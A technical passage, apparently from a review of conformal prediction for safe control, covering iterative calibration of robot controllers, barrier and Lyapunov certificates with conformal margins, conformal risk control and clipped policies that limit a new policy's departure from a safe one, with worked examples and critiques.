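| 3 | One calibration | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% | 0.65 |
| 3 | Repeated search | 1.0% | 87.5% | 11.0% | 1.04 |
| 3 | Search with retraining | 0.0% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0.49 |

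With two vehicles, the search halved the detour, but there was one collision in 200 runs. With three vehicles, the search alone was no more successful than a single calibration, and its detours were longer. Most of the improvement in the three-vehicle case came from retraining the predictor.

The three-vehicle search also didn't settle. It met the stopping rule after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the clearances started to change again, especially with little smoothing. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable. Even a search that ends with few collisions can pass through unsafe clearances. In the two-vehicle test, collisions rose from 0% in the first round to 6.5% in the second, then fell to 0.5% in the fourth. The guarantee applies only at the fixed point, so it does not cover the earlier rounds.

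### Allowing for the change before making it

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to make each new policy safe from its first run. They update the controller in episodes. Before each update, they add to the latest quantile an upper bound on how much the new policy could raise any run's score:

new margin ≥ old quantile + largest possible increase in the score.

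Their 2025 paper does this for robots among reacting agents. The 2026 paper applies it to a robot with an imperfect model of its own motion. The score is the largest model error during a run, and the margin r is the error the controller guards against. The data can change even if no other agent reacts, because a more cautious robot visits different states, where the model makes different errors.

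The margin enters one of two certificates. A barrier certificate uses a function h that is zero or positive exactly in the safety set. The controller may only choose commands for which

predicted rate of change of h + γh ≥ r · (steepness of h)

where γ is now a rate that the designer chooses. If the model error never exceeds r, then h(t) is at least e^(−γt) times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

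A Lyapunov certificate shows that the system approaches a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright. It uses a function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and requires

predicted rate of change of V + cV ≤ −r · (steepness of V).

V then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). With c = 0.5, at most 14% of its starting value remains after four seconds.

Calibrating only once can make a safe system unsafe. In the paper's example, a robot starts at a position x between 0 and 1 and must not go below 0. In the model, a command u produces velocity u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. The original controller always commands −0.3, so the robot moves away from the boundary and every run is safe. Over two seconds, the 90% quantile of the model error is 1.34. A barrier controller with this margin and γ = 0.5 commands at least 0.84, which would move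 the robot away from the boundary if the model were right. In reality, the robot moves toward the boundary and crosses it within 1.2 seconds in every run. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start, so it always exceeds the margin. The example is extreme, but it shows that adding a safety margin can itself cause the failure.

### How much can a new policy change the errors?

To bound the increase, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compare two runs that start in the same state under different policies. Suppose the policies' commands differ by at most d in any state. The gap between the two runs then grows at a rate of at most

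Λ · gap + L · d

where L measures how strongly the motion responds to commands, and Λ measures how strongly it responds to the state, both directly and through the controller. By Grönwall's inequality, the gap after T seconds is at most

d · (L/Λ) · (e^(ΛT) − 1).

With L = Λ = 1, this is 1.7d after one second and 147d after five. The change in the score is at most this value times how steeply the model error varies, plus the direct effect of the different commands.

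The controller's commands also depend on the margin. Combining both effects gives a constant κ, the most that the score can change per unit change in the margin. The new margin must therefore satisfy

r_new ≥ q + κ · |r_new − r_old|

where q is the latest quantile. If q is below the old margin, the smallest solution is (q + κ · r_old)/(1 + κ). If q is above it, the solution is (q − κ · r_old)/(1 − κ), provided κ is below 1. In a simulation with six quadcopters in the 2025 paper, the starting margin was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first quantile was 1.31 metres. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, and by the fifth update it was about 1.02.

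Safety in each episode doesn't require these margins to converge. The theorem guarantees that they approach a fixed point, up to sampling error, if κ is below 1/3. Each episode then multiplies their distance from that point by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1. While the margins are shrinking, the multiplier is at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for any κ below 1. This probably explains why the quadcopters' margins settled even though κ was 0.6.

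But the values of κ are the least convincing part of the experiments. The 2026 paper used 0.8 for a pendulum, 0.3 for a maze and 0.6 for a quadcopter, and its worst-case formula does not support the maze value. A maze run lasted 12 seconds, and away from obstacles the robot's speed was 0.6 times its distance from the goal. This alone makes the formula's exponential term e^(0.6 × 12), or about 1,300, and a rough calculation puts κ in the hundreds. The true sensitivity is presumably far lower, because steering towards a goal brings neighbouring paths together, while the formula treats every response as driving them apart. The paper also allows the sensitivity to be estimated from data, with some loss of confidence.

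The formula also assumes that commands vary gradually with the state, which can fail near the target of a Lyapunov controller. For a robot on a line with V = x², the certificate requires the robot to move toward the target at a speed of at least r, even when it is just to the left or right of it, so the command reverses abruptly at the target.

### Coverage, safety and cost

The table gives results from the last episode of the pendulum and maze simulations. A run counts as covered if its model error stayed within the margin, and the target was to cover 90% of runs.

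| Method | Pendulum, covered | Pendulum, stable | Maze, margin | Maze, covered | Maze, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0% | 36% | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| Calibrated once | 98% | 100% | 2.25 | 67% | 100% |
| New quantile each episode | 99% | 100% | 2.34 | 87% | 100% |
| Quantile plus bound | 100% | 100% | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

Having some margin mattered far more for safety than the method used to calculate it. In the maze, only the full method met its coverage target, but the two simpler methods were just as safe. The effect of poor calibration was clearer when a quadcopter flew between columns. Calibrating once produced a margin so large that the quadcopter got stuck, while the iterative method produced one that let it through.

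The correction was needed more in the 2025 simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor did not account for this. A single calibration gave a clearance of about 0.54, which allowed more efficient routes but covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths. With the correction, the clearance settled near 0.78 and kept its 90% coverage. Replacing the clearance with the new quantile in each episode, without the bound, reduced coverage to near zero in the early episodes.

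With the six quadcopters, all the methods avoided every collision, probably because the other five had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The correction instead improved efficiency, raising the reward for progress towards the goal from about 1.6 to 2.68. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues computed a separate quantile for each of the five other quadcopters and used the largest. This doesn't make the guarantee hold for all five together, although they say it does. If each prediction holds with 90% probability, the probability that all five hold together is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. Scoring each run by its worst error over all five would fix this. Coverage still stayed above 90% in the test, perhaps because the allowance for sampling error raised the level for each quadcopter to nearly 99%.

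### Reactions, fresh runs and repeated episodes

The episodic guarantee assumes that a small change in the robot's movements causes only a small change in anyone's path. This can fail when pedestrians make yes-or-no decisions. A person who would cross in front of a car at 30 km/h may wait if it approaches at 31, and a few seconds later the two possible paths are several metres apart. No finite sensitivity can account for such a jump. If only 1% of people are that close to changing their minds, the quantile may hardly change, but the proof requires the bound to hold in every run. A designer could perhaps count such people among the permitted 10% of failures.

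Each episode also needs fresh recordings under the current policy. To be 95% confident of 90% coverage, the method raises the quantile's level by the same amount as for a PAC prediction set without a shift. The raised level is usable only with at least 150 runs, or about 15,000 for 99% coverage. Using the largest recorded score as the quantile would be less conservative and would need only 29 runs for 90% coverage or 299 for 99%. The car simulation used 1,000 runs in each of 20 episodes, which on a real road would mean 20,000 encounters with pedestrians. The runs would also have to be independent draws from the same population. The bound covers only shifts that the controller causes, so it doesn't account for a change from mostly commuters in the morning's recordings to mostly tourists in the evening.

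The guarantee also covers each episode separately. If each episode has a 5% chance of an invalid margin, the guarantee does not ensure that all 20 margins are valid. Keeping the total chance of an invalid margin at 5% would take at least 300 runs per episode. Even with a valid margin, a 90% target permits 20 unsafe runs among the 200 that the team records for the next update. The first policy also needs separate justification. The 2025 paper assumes that the team knows a safe starting clearance, while the 2026 paper allows an unsafe start but does not guarantee safety for it. If the required clearance leaves no path through the crowd, the robot has no certified plan.

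### Responding during the run

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) avoid both the sensitivity bound and the separate episodes in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*. Their robot updates a conformal threshold as it runs and uses the threshold to choose its behaviour. As in adaptive conformal inference, the threshold rises after each miss and falls slightly after each prediction that holds. With their step size, a tenth of the largest possible error, the share of misses over W time steps exceeds the target by at most about 11/W, or one percentage point over 1,100 time steps.

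Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway with 50 other cars. A network predicts how close the nearest car will be three steps later, with higher values for closer cars. The controller adds the threshold to this prediction and switches from a fast policy to a safe one when the sum is too high. They also used reinforcement learning to train a policy that receives the threshold as an input and has to learn how to use it.

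All the policies were trained at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then tested with higher speed limits. Each run ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. The table gives the average duration and speed.

| Policy | Limit 30 | Limit 40 | Limit 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s |
| Trained on the threshold | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s |
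| Simple switching | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

Switching was about a sixth slower than the fast policy at the familiar limit, but at the highest limit its runs lasted more than twice as long. At equal collision rates, it was also faster than five alternatives, including an ensemble and the same switching rule without the threshold. The learned policy did worse than simple switching at every limit, so a controller given an uncertainty estimate won't necessarily learn to use it. Huang and colleagues also tested the approach on a real four-legged robot, which adjusted its speed to keep its camera-based position estimates accurate.

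The long-run guarantee requires the true outcome to arrive soon after each prediction. Huang and colleagues extend it to a controller that influences its own data by also assuming that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that errors become rare enough if the threshold stays high for long enough. A robot that can slow down or stop may well satisfy this assumption, but the car they controlled on the simulated highway could not drive slower than 20 metres per second. The guarantee also covers wrong predictions rather than collisions, and a collision can end the run before the threshold has had time to rise.

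## Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

With iterative policy updates, a team has to run each new policy to find out what errors it causes. If a policy chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, as a language model does, the team can estimate its risk, such as the share of its actions that violate a constraint, in advance. Suppose a trusted policy π₀ has produced a record of actions and losses. As in an audit, the team can weight each recorded loss by the density ratio

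π(action | situation) / π₀(action | situation)

to estimate the risk of another policy π. Here the team knows the ratio exactly, because the two policies face the same situations and differ only in how often they choose each action.

*Conformal Policy Control*, from the 2026 ICML conference, uses such records to decide how far a new policy can depart from the trusted one.

### The boldest candidate that passes

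A team that estimates the risk of every candidate policy and deploys the least conservative one whose estimate is within the tolerance can end up with a policy whose true risk exceeds it. Suppose the tolerance is 10%, ten candidates each have a true risk of 12%, and the team estimates each risk from 100 separate actions. Each candidate has about a one-in-three chance of an estimate of 10% or less, so there is about a 98% chance that at least one passes and the team deploys a policy with a 12% risk.

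The protein engineer faced the same selection problem, except that here the team favors candidates whose risk estimates are too low rather than those whose predictions are too high. The risk estimates usually come from the same records and tend to be wrong together, so a bad candidate passes less often than it would if the errors were independent, though the bias remains.

### Conformal risk control

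*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a way to choose a setting from data without this bias, for certain losses. Each example i has a loss Lᵢ(λ) between 0 and B, where λ is a setting and larger values are more cautious. With n calibration examples, the procedure picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The B takes the place of the new example's unknown loss. The expected loss on the new example is then at most α. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which λ is the interval's half-width and the loss is 1 if the interval misses the true value and 0 otherwise. With calibration errors of 1 to 9 and α = 0.2, one miss is allowed because (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, so the half-width is again 8.

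The proof compares this choice with an ideal one. If we knew all n + 1 losses, we could pick the smallest λ at which their average is at most α. Since the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss at that setting is also at most α. The real procedure replaces the new example's loss with B, so it never picks a smaller λ than the ideal one. If no loss rises as λ grows, the real choice is at least as safe.

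That last step fails when a loss can rise with λ. Suppose a language model's answer contains three claims, a filter removes those with confidence below λ, and the loss is the share of kept claims that are false. The model has 90% confidence in a false claim and 80% and 70% in two true ones. At λ = 0.65 the filter keeps all three, so the loss is 1/3. At λ = 0.85 it keeps only the false one, so the loss rises to 1. At λ = 0.95 it keeps nothing and the loss is zero. For losses like this, *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the procedure's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

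One repair is to replace each loss at a given setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can greatly overstate the losses. Suppose one answer has a loss of 0.4 at λ = 0.5, another has a loss of 0.4 at λ = 0.7, and both have zero loss elsewhere. Their average loss never exceeds 0.2, but after the repair it is 0.4 at every λ up to 0.5.

### Searching from the safe end

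The generalised version in *Conformal Policy Control* applies the repair to the average instead of to each loss. It starts at the most cautious setting, moves towards less cautious ones, and stops before the adjusted average first exceeds α. Suppose α is 10% and the adjusted average is 9% at λ = 0.2, 14% at 0.4, 8% at 0.6 and 3% at 0.8. The original procedure picks 0.2, but the new one stops at 0.6 because the average at 0.4 is above 10%.

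On its own, this direction of search doesn't guarantee the target risk of α. The paper gives a counterexample with three loss functions, where the largest possible loss is 1.5α. Whichever function belongs to the new example, the procedure uses the other two to choose a setting at which the new example has the largest possible loss. The chosen setting is different in each case, so the procedure is very sensitive to which examples it is given.

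The theorem therefore includes a measure of this sensitivity. If no loss changes by more than K per unit of λ, and replacing one calibration example moves the chosen λ by at most ε on average, the expected loss is at most α + Kε. With K = 2 and ε = 0.005, Kε adds one percentage point to the bound. A user who knows K can lower the target enough to guarantee an expected loss of at most α.

### Clipping the new policy

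Many losses don't depend on a setting at all. Either a cell can produce a given protein or it can't, whatever threshold the designer picks. But she can change how often her policy proposes proteins that are likely to fail. *Conformal Policy Control* does this with a clipped policy,

π^(β)(action | situation) ∝ min(π_new(action | situation), β · π₀(action | situation)),

where β controls how bold the policy is.

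Suppose one action is harmless and another fails 30% of the time. The safe policy chooses the harmless action 90% of the time and the risky one 10% of the time, so its risk is 3%. The new policy chooses the harmless action 20% of the time and the risky one 80% of the time, presumably because the risky action has a higher reward, and its risk is 24%. At β = 1, the smaller of the two policies' probabilities is 0.2 for the harmless action and 0.1 for the risky one. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 67% and 33%.

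| β | Harmless action before dividing | Risky action before dividing | Probability of risky action | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.022 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% | 24% |

As β increases, the clipped policy moves from the safe policy to the new one. β limits the ratio of the clipped policy to the safe policy before the division, but the final ratio can exceed β. At β = 1, for example, the clipped policy takes the risky action 3.3 times as often as the safe policy.

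A team can sample from the clipped policy without retraining by drawing an action from the new policy and accepting it with probability min(1, β · π₀/π_new). At β = 1, this always accepts the harmless action and accepts the risky one an eighth of the time. Only 30% of proposals pass, so each action takes about 3.3 proposals. For a small β, drawing proposals from the safe policy is more efficient. Neither method requires summing over all actions, which would be impossible for long protein sequences or texts.

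### Calibrating β from safe records

Suppose the safe policy has taken 100 actions, of which 90 were harmless and ten were risky, and three of the risky ones failed. The tolerance is 10%. For each β, the team weights every record by the clipped policy's probability of its action divided by the safe policy's. At β = 1, the weight is 0.67/0.9 = 0.74 for a harmless action and 0.33/0.1 = 3.33 for a risky one, and the weights add up to 100. The next action is unknown, so it gets the largest possible weight, 3.33, and the worst possible loss, 1. The adjusted risk is

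(3 × 3.33 + 3.33 × 1) / (100 + 3.33) = 12.9%.

This is above the tolerance, although the true risk at β = 1 is exactly 10%. At β = 0.5 the adjusted risk is 7.8%. The search starts at the safe end and stops at β = 0.69, where the true risk is 7.7%. With 1,000 records in the same proportions, the search would stop at β = 0.96, where the true risk is 9.7%.

In this example the risk rises steadily with β, but it doesn't always. Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, while the new policy chooses them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. Only B can fail, again 30% of the time. As β grows, the risk climbs from 2.7% to almost 19%, then falls to 6% as C becomes more common. Even with perfect knowledge of the risks, a search with a tolerance of 10% would stop at β = 0.59 and never reach the new policy, whose 6% risk is acceptable. The reason for this caution is that 100 safe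 records would typically include only one of action C, and that record would need a weight of 70.

After the first round, the records come from several policies. The exact weights are then the permutation weights for repeated feedback covariate shift, which take too much computation, so the method treats all the records as draws from a mixture of the past policies. Data from each permitted step can make the next step easier to justify, because it can lower the weights of risky records. For example, if half the records come from the safe policy and half from the clipped policy at β = 1, the risky action has probability 0.22 under the mixture. At β = 2, a risky record has a weight of 0.5/0.22 = 2.3, compared with 5 if all the records came from the safe policy.

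### The guarantee and its stability term

The main theorem of *Conformal Policy Control* limits the expected loss of the deployed policy to

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration record replaces another. The theorem assumes exact weights, losses between 0 and B, a safe policy whose risk is at most α, and policies that all give some probability to the same actions.

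Clipping makes the policy change smoothly with β, because doubling β can at most double or halve the probability of any action. The method therefore doesn't assume that the loss changes smoothly. Designers can verify the policy's smoothness from their own formula, whereas for a filter on claims, the smoothness has to come from the data.

However, clipping doesn't make the choice of β stable. With four failures in the 100 records instead of three, β falls from 0.69 to 0.51. A rough calculation for this example gives an ε of about 0.09 with 100 records and 0.009 with 1,000. With a tolerance of 10%, the theorem limits the risk to about 18% with 100 records and 11% with 1,000. The average risk can be well below these limits, but a team that needs a proven limit of 10% has to collect more records or set a lower target.

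*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on how large such terms are. It shows that any calibration procedure controls risk up to the amount by which leaving one example out of the data changes its average loss, as long as the order of the data doesn't matter. The paper's settings can have several dimensions, while the generalised search has only one. But these settings change the loss for each example, as a confidence threshold does, and the paper doesn't cover choosing a policy.

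His bound is loose for losses with no regular shape. With 1,000 examples and 101 possible thresholds, it allows the risk to exceed the target by about 7.5 percentage points. The bound is much tighter if the average loss crosses the target once and steeply, because one example then barely moves the crossing point. In that case, the possible excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

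Angelopoulos also estimates the term directly by resampling the calibration data. For an image classifier that abstains when its confidence is low, the estimate was 0.006 with 1,000 calibration images. A correction raised accuracy on the answered images from just below the 90% target to slightly above it. The estimate was about 0.00007 for outlining tumours with a limit on the share of wrongly marked pixels. He doesn't prove that resampling gives a valid estimate, so the corrected procedure's guarantee is only approximate.

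Angelopoulos takes the boldest setting that passes, even if a more cautious one fails, so his choice is never more conservative than the one found by searching from the safe end. The trade-off is that his theorem uses a form of stability that is generally harder to satisfy. A team using policy control could perhaps estimate ε by resampling too, with the same reservation.

### Fewer false medical claims

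The first experiment in *Conformal Policy Control* tests the generalised search without policy control. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo generated answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into single claims. A filter then removed the claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false.

The average loss stayed within the tolerance at every level from 0.5% to 10%. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. The alternatives were repairing each loss separately and Learn Then Test, a method that limits the risk with high probability instead of on average.

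The guarantee covers only claims that the annotator, also GPT-3.5-Turbo, counted as false. It compared each claim with a reference answer, so a false claim it failed to recognise would count as true. A 10% average also allows one false claim in every ten-claim answer. Earlier work limited the chance that an answer contains any false claim, which is stricter at the same percentage.

### Active learning under a constraint

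The second experiment applies the full method to active learning on three regression datasets, which cover robot-arm movements, aircraft-wing noise and medical spending. None of the datasets comes with a constraint, so Prinster and colleagues created one that records with unusual combinations of features were likely to violate. A learner that seeks uncertainty tends to prefer such records. Each learner started with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and then chose ten more, one at a time.

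The method held violations at the tolerance of 0.2 while the prediction error fell. In some cases the limited learner predicted better than the unlimited one. The suggested explanation is that it wasted fewer labels on infeasible records, but the experiment's design also helped, because infeasible records had noisier labels and a learner that avoided them got better data. If the unusual records had been the most informative, avoiding them would probably have made predictions worse.

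The published settings are also hard to reconcile with the result. They make about half of the pool infeasible, and the starting distribution, which serves as the safe policy, is only 2.7 times as likely to choose the most typical record as the least typical one. It would therefore choose infeasible records at least 27% of the time, which exceeds the tolerance. Either the experiment used stronger settings than the appendix describes, or the safe policy did not meet the theorem's first condition.

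### Designing sequences

The third experiment is closest to the protein engineer's problem. It uses an Ehrlich function, an artificial test that imitates the design of biological molecules. The task is to find a sequence of 32 symbols that contains four hidden patterns, but certain pairs of neighbouring symbols make a sequence infeasible. The safe policy is a language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements that a simpler search found starting from one feasible sequence. In each later round, the model trains on comparisons between its own sequences, and the method clips the resulting policy before drawing new sequences.

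The infeasible share quickly rose above 80% without control. With control, the tolerance determined the share, and the scores still improved over time. Some controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations.

But the tolerances that improved optimisation were above 0.6, so more than six in ten sequences could still be infeasible. That may be acceptable when a failure only wastes a test. Flying a drone or treating patients would require a tolerance of 1% or 5%, and these results provide little evidence about whether safety and performance go together at that level.

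### Compared with a tuned penalty

The usual way to keep a new policy close to an old one is to penalise or limit the divergence between them during training. This works as a safeguard because a small change in behaviour can cause only a small change in risk. But a divergence limit doesn't correspond to a particular failure rate. In the two-action example, the clipped policy at β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.20 from the safe policy and a risk of 10%. If the risky action failed 3% of the time instead of 30%, the divergence would be the same but the risk would be 1%.

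A bound that uses only the divergence must hold even if the actions that become more common always fail. The clipped policy moves 23 percentage points of probability to the risky action, so this bound on its risk is 3% + 23% = 26%. Policy control gives a tighter bound because it also uses the recorded losses.

Without such a calculation, teams have to tune the penalty by trial and error, and finding one that gives a 10% risk can mean running several policies that exceed it. *Conformal Policy Control* illustrates this on a simulated two-dimensional search with unknown constraints and a tolerance of 0.4. The standard optimiser's violation rate was above 0.4 at all three sampling temperatures tested. With policy control, the rate stayed well below 0.4, and the reward was similar or better. The test varied a temperature rather than a divergence penalty, so it shows the risk of tuning in general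 but doesn't compare the method with a well-tuned penalty.

The two can also be combined, since any training method can supply the new policy, including one with a divergence penalty. A more general version of the theorem covers other control parameters, provided the policy changes smoothly enough as they change. A team could therefore calibrate a penalty's weight in the same way, but it would have to produce and evaluate a policy for each value of the weight.

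### What the guarantee needs

All the policy-control experiments replace the exact weights with the mixture approximation, which ignores how each policy depended on earlier results. As with the shortened weights for repeated protein design, the support for the mixture approximation is experimental. The experiments also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of proposals. If the sample misses a rare action with a very large weight, the adjusted risk is too low.

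The distribution of situations must also stay the same. If the risky action began to fail 60% of the time because harder cases arrived, the clipped policy at β = 1 would have a risk of 20% instead of 10%, and this increase would not appear in the old records. A monitor could detect such a context shift after deployment. The distribution can also change because people react to the new policy, like the pedestrians around the delivery robot.

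The method requires a safe policy whose risk is somewhat below the tolerance. If that risk is 3% and the tolerance is 3.5%, the adjustment for the next action means that even the safe policy passes only after about 190 records with the expected number of failures. The method uses the safe policy even if it doesn't pass. Prinster and colleagues note that a user who knows little can set a loose tolerance and start from almost any baseline, but the guarantee is then equally loose.

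The learner also can't try any action that the safe policy never takes, because the clipped probability of that action is zero for every β. If the safe policy is a controller that always gives the same command in the same state, the new policy can only give that command too, so the method suits language models and randomised design programs better than the drone controllers described earlier. The method also needs the probability of each action under both policies, which some generative models can't supply.

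Like marginal coverage, the guarantee is an average over situations and calibration data. Suppose the 100 safe records always contain ten risky actions. In 2.8% of cases, none of the ten fails. The adjusted risk of the new policy is then 7.4%, so the method deploys it unchanged, although its true risk is 24%. The deployed risk exceeds the 10% limit in 38% of cases, but it averages about 9% over all cases, which satisfies the guarantee. A team that gets only one chance to deploy may prefer a high-probability method such as Learn Then Test, although such a method usually gives a more cautious setting.
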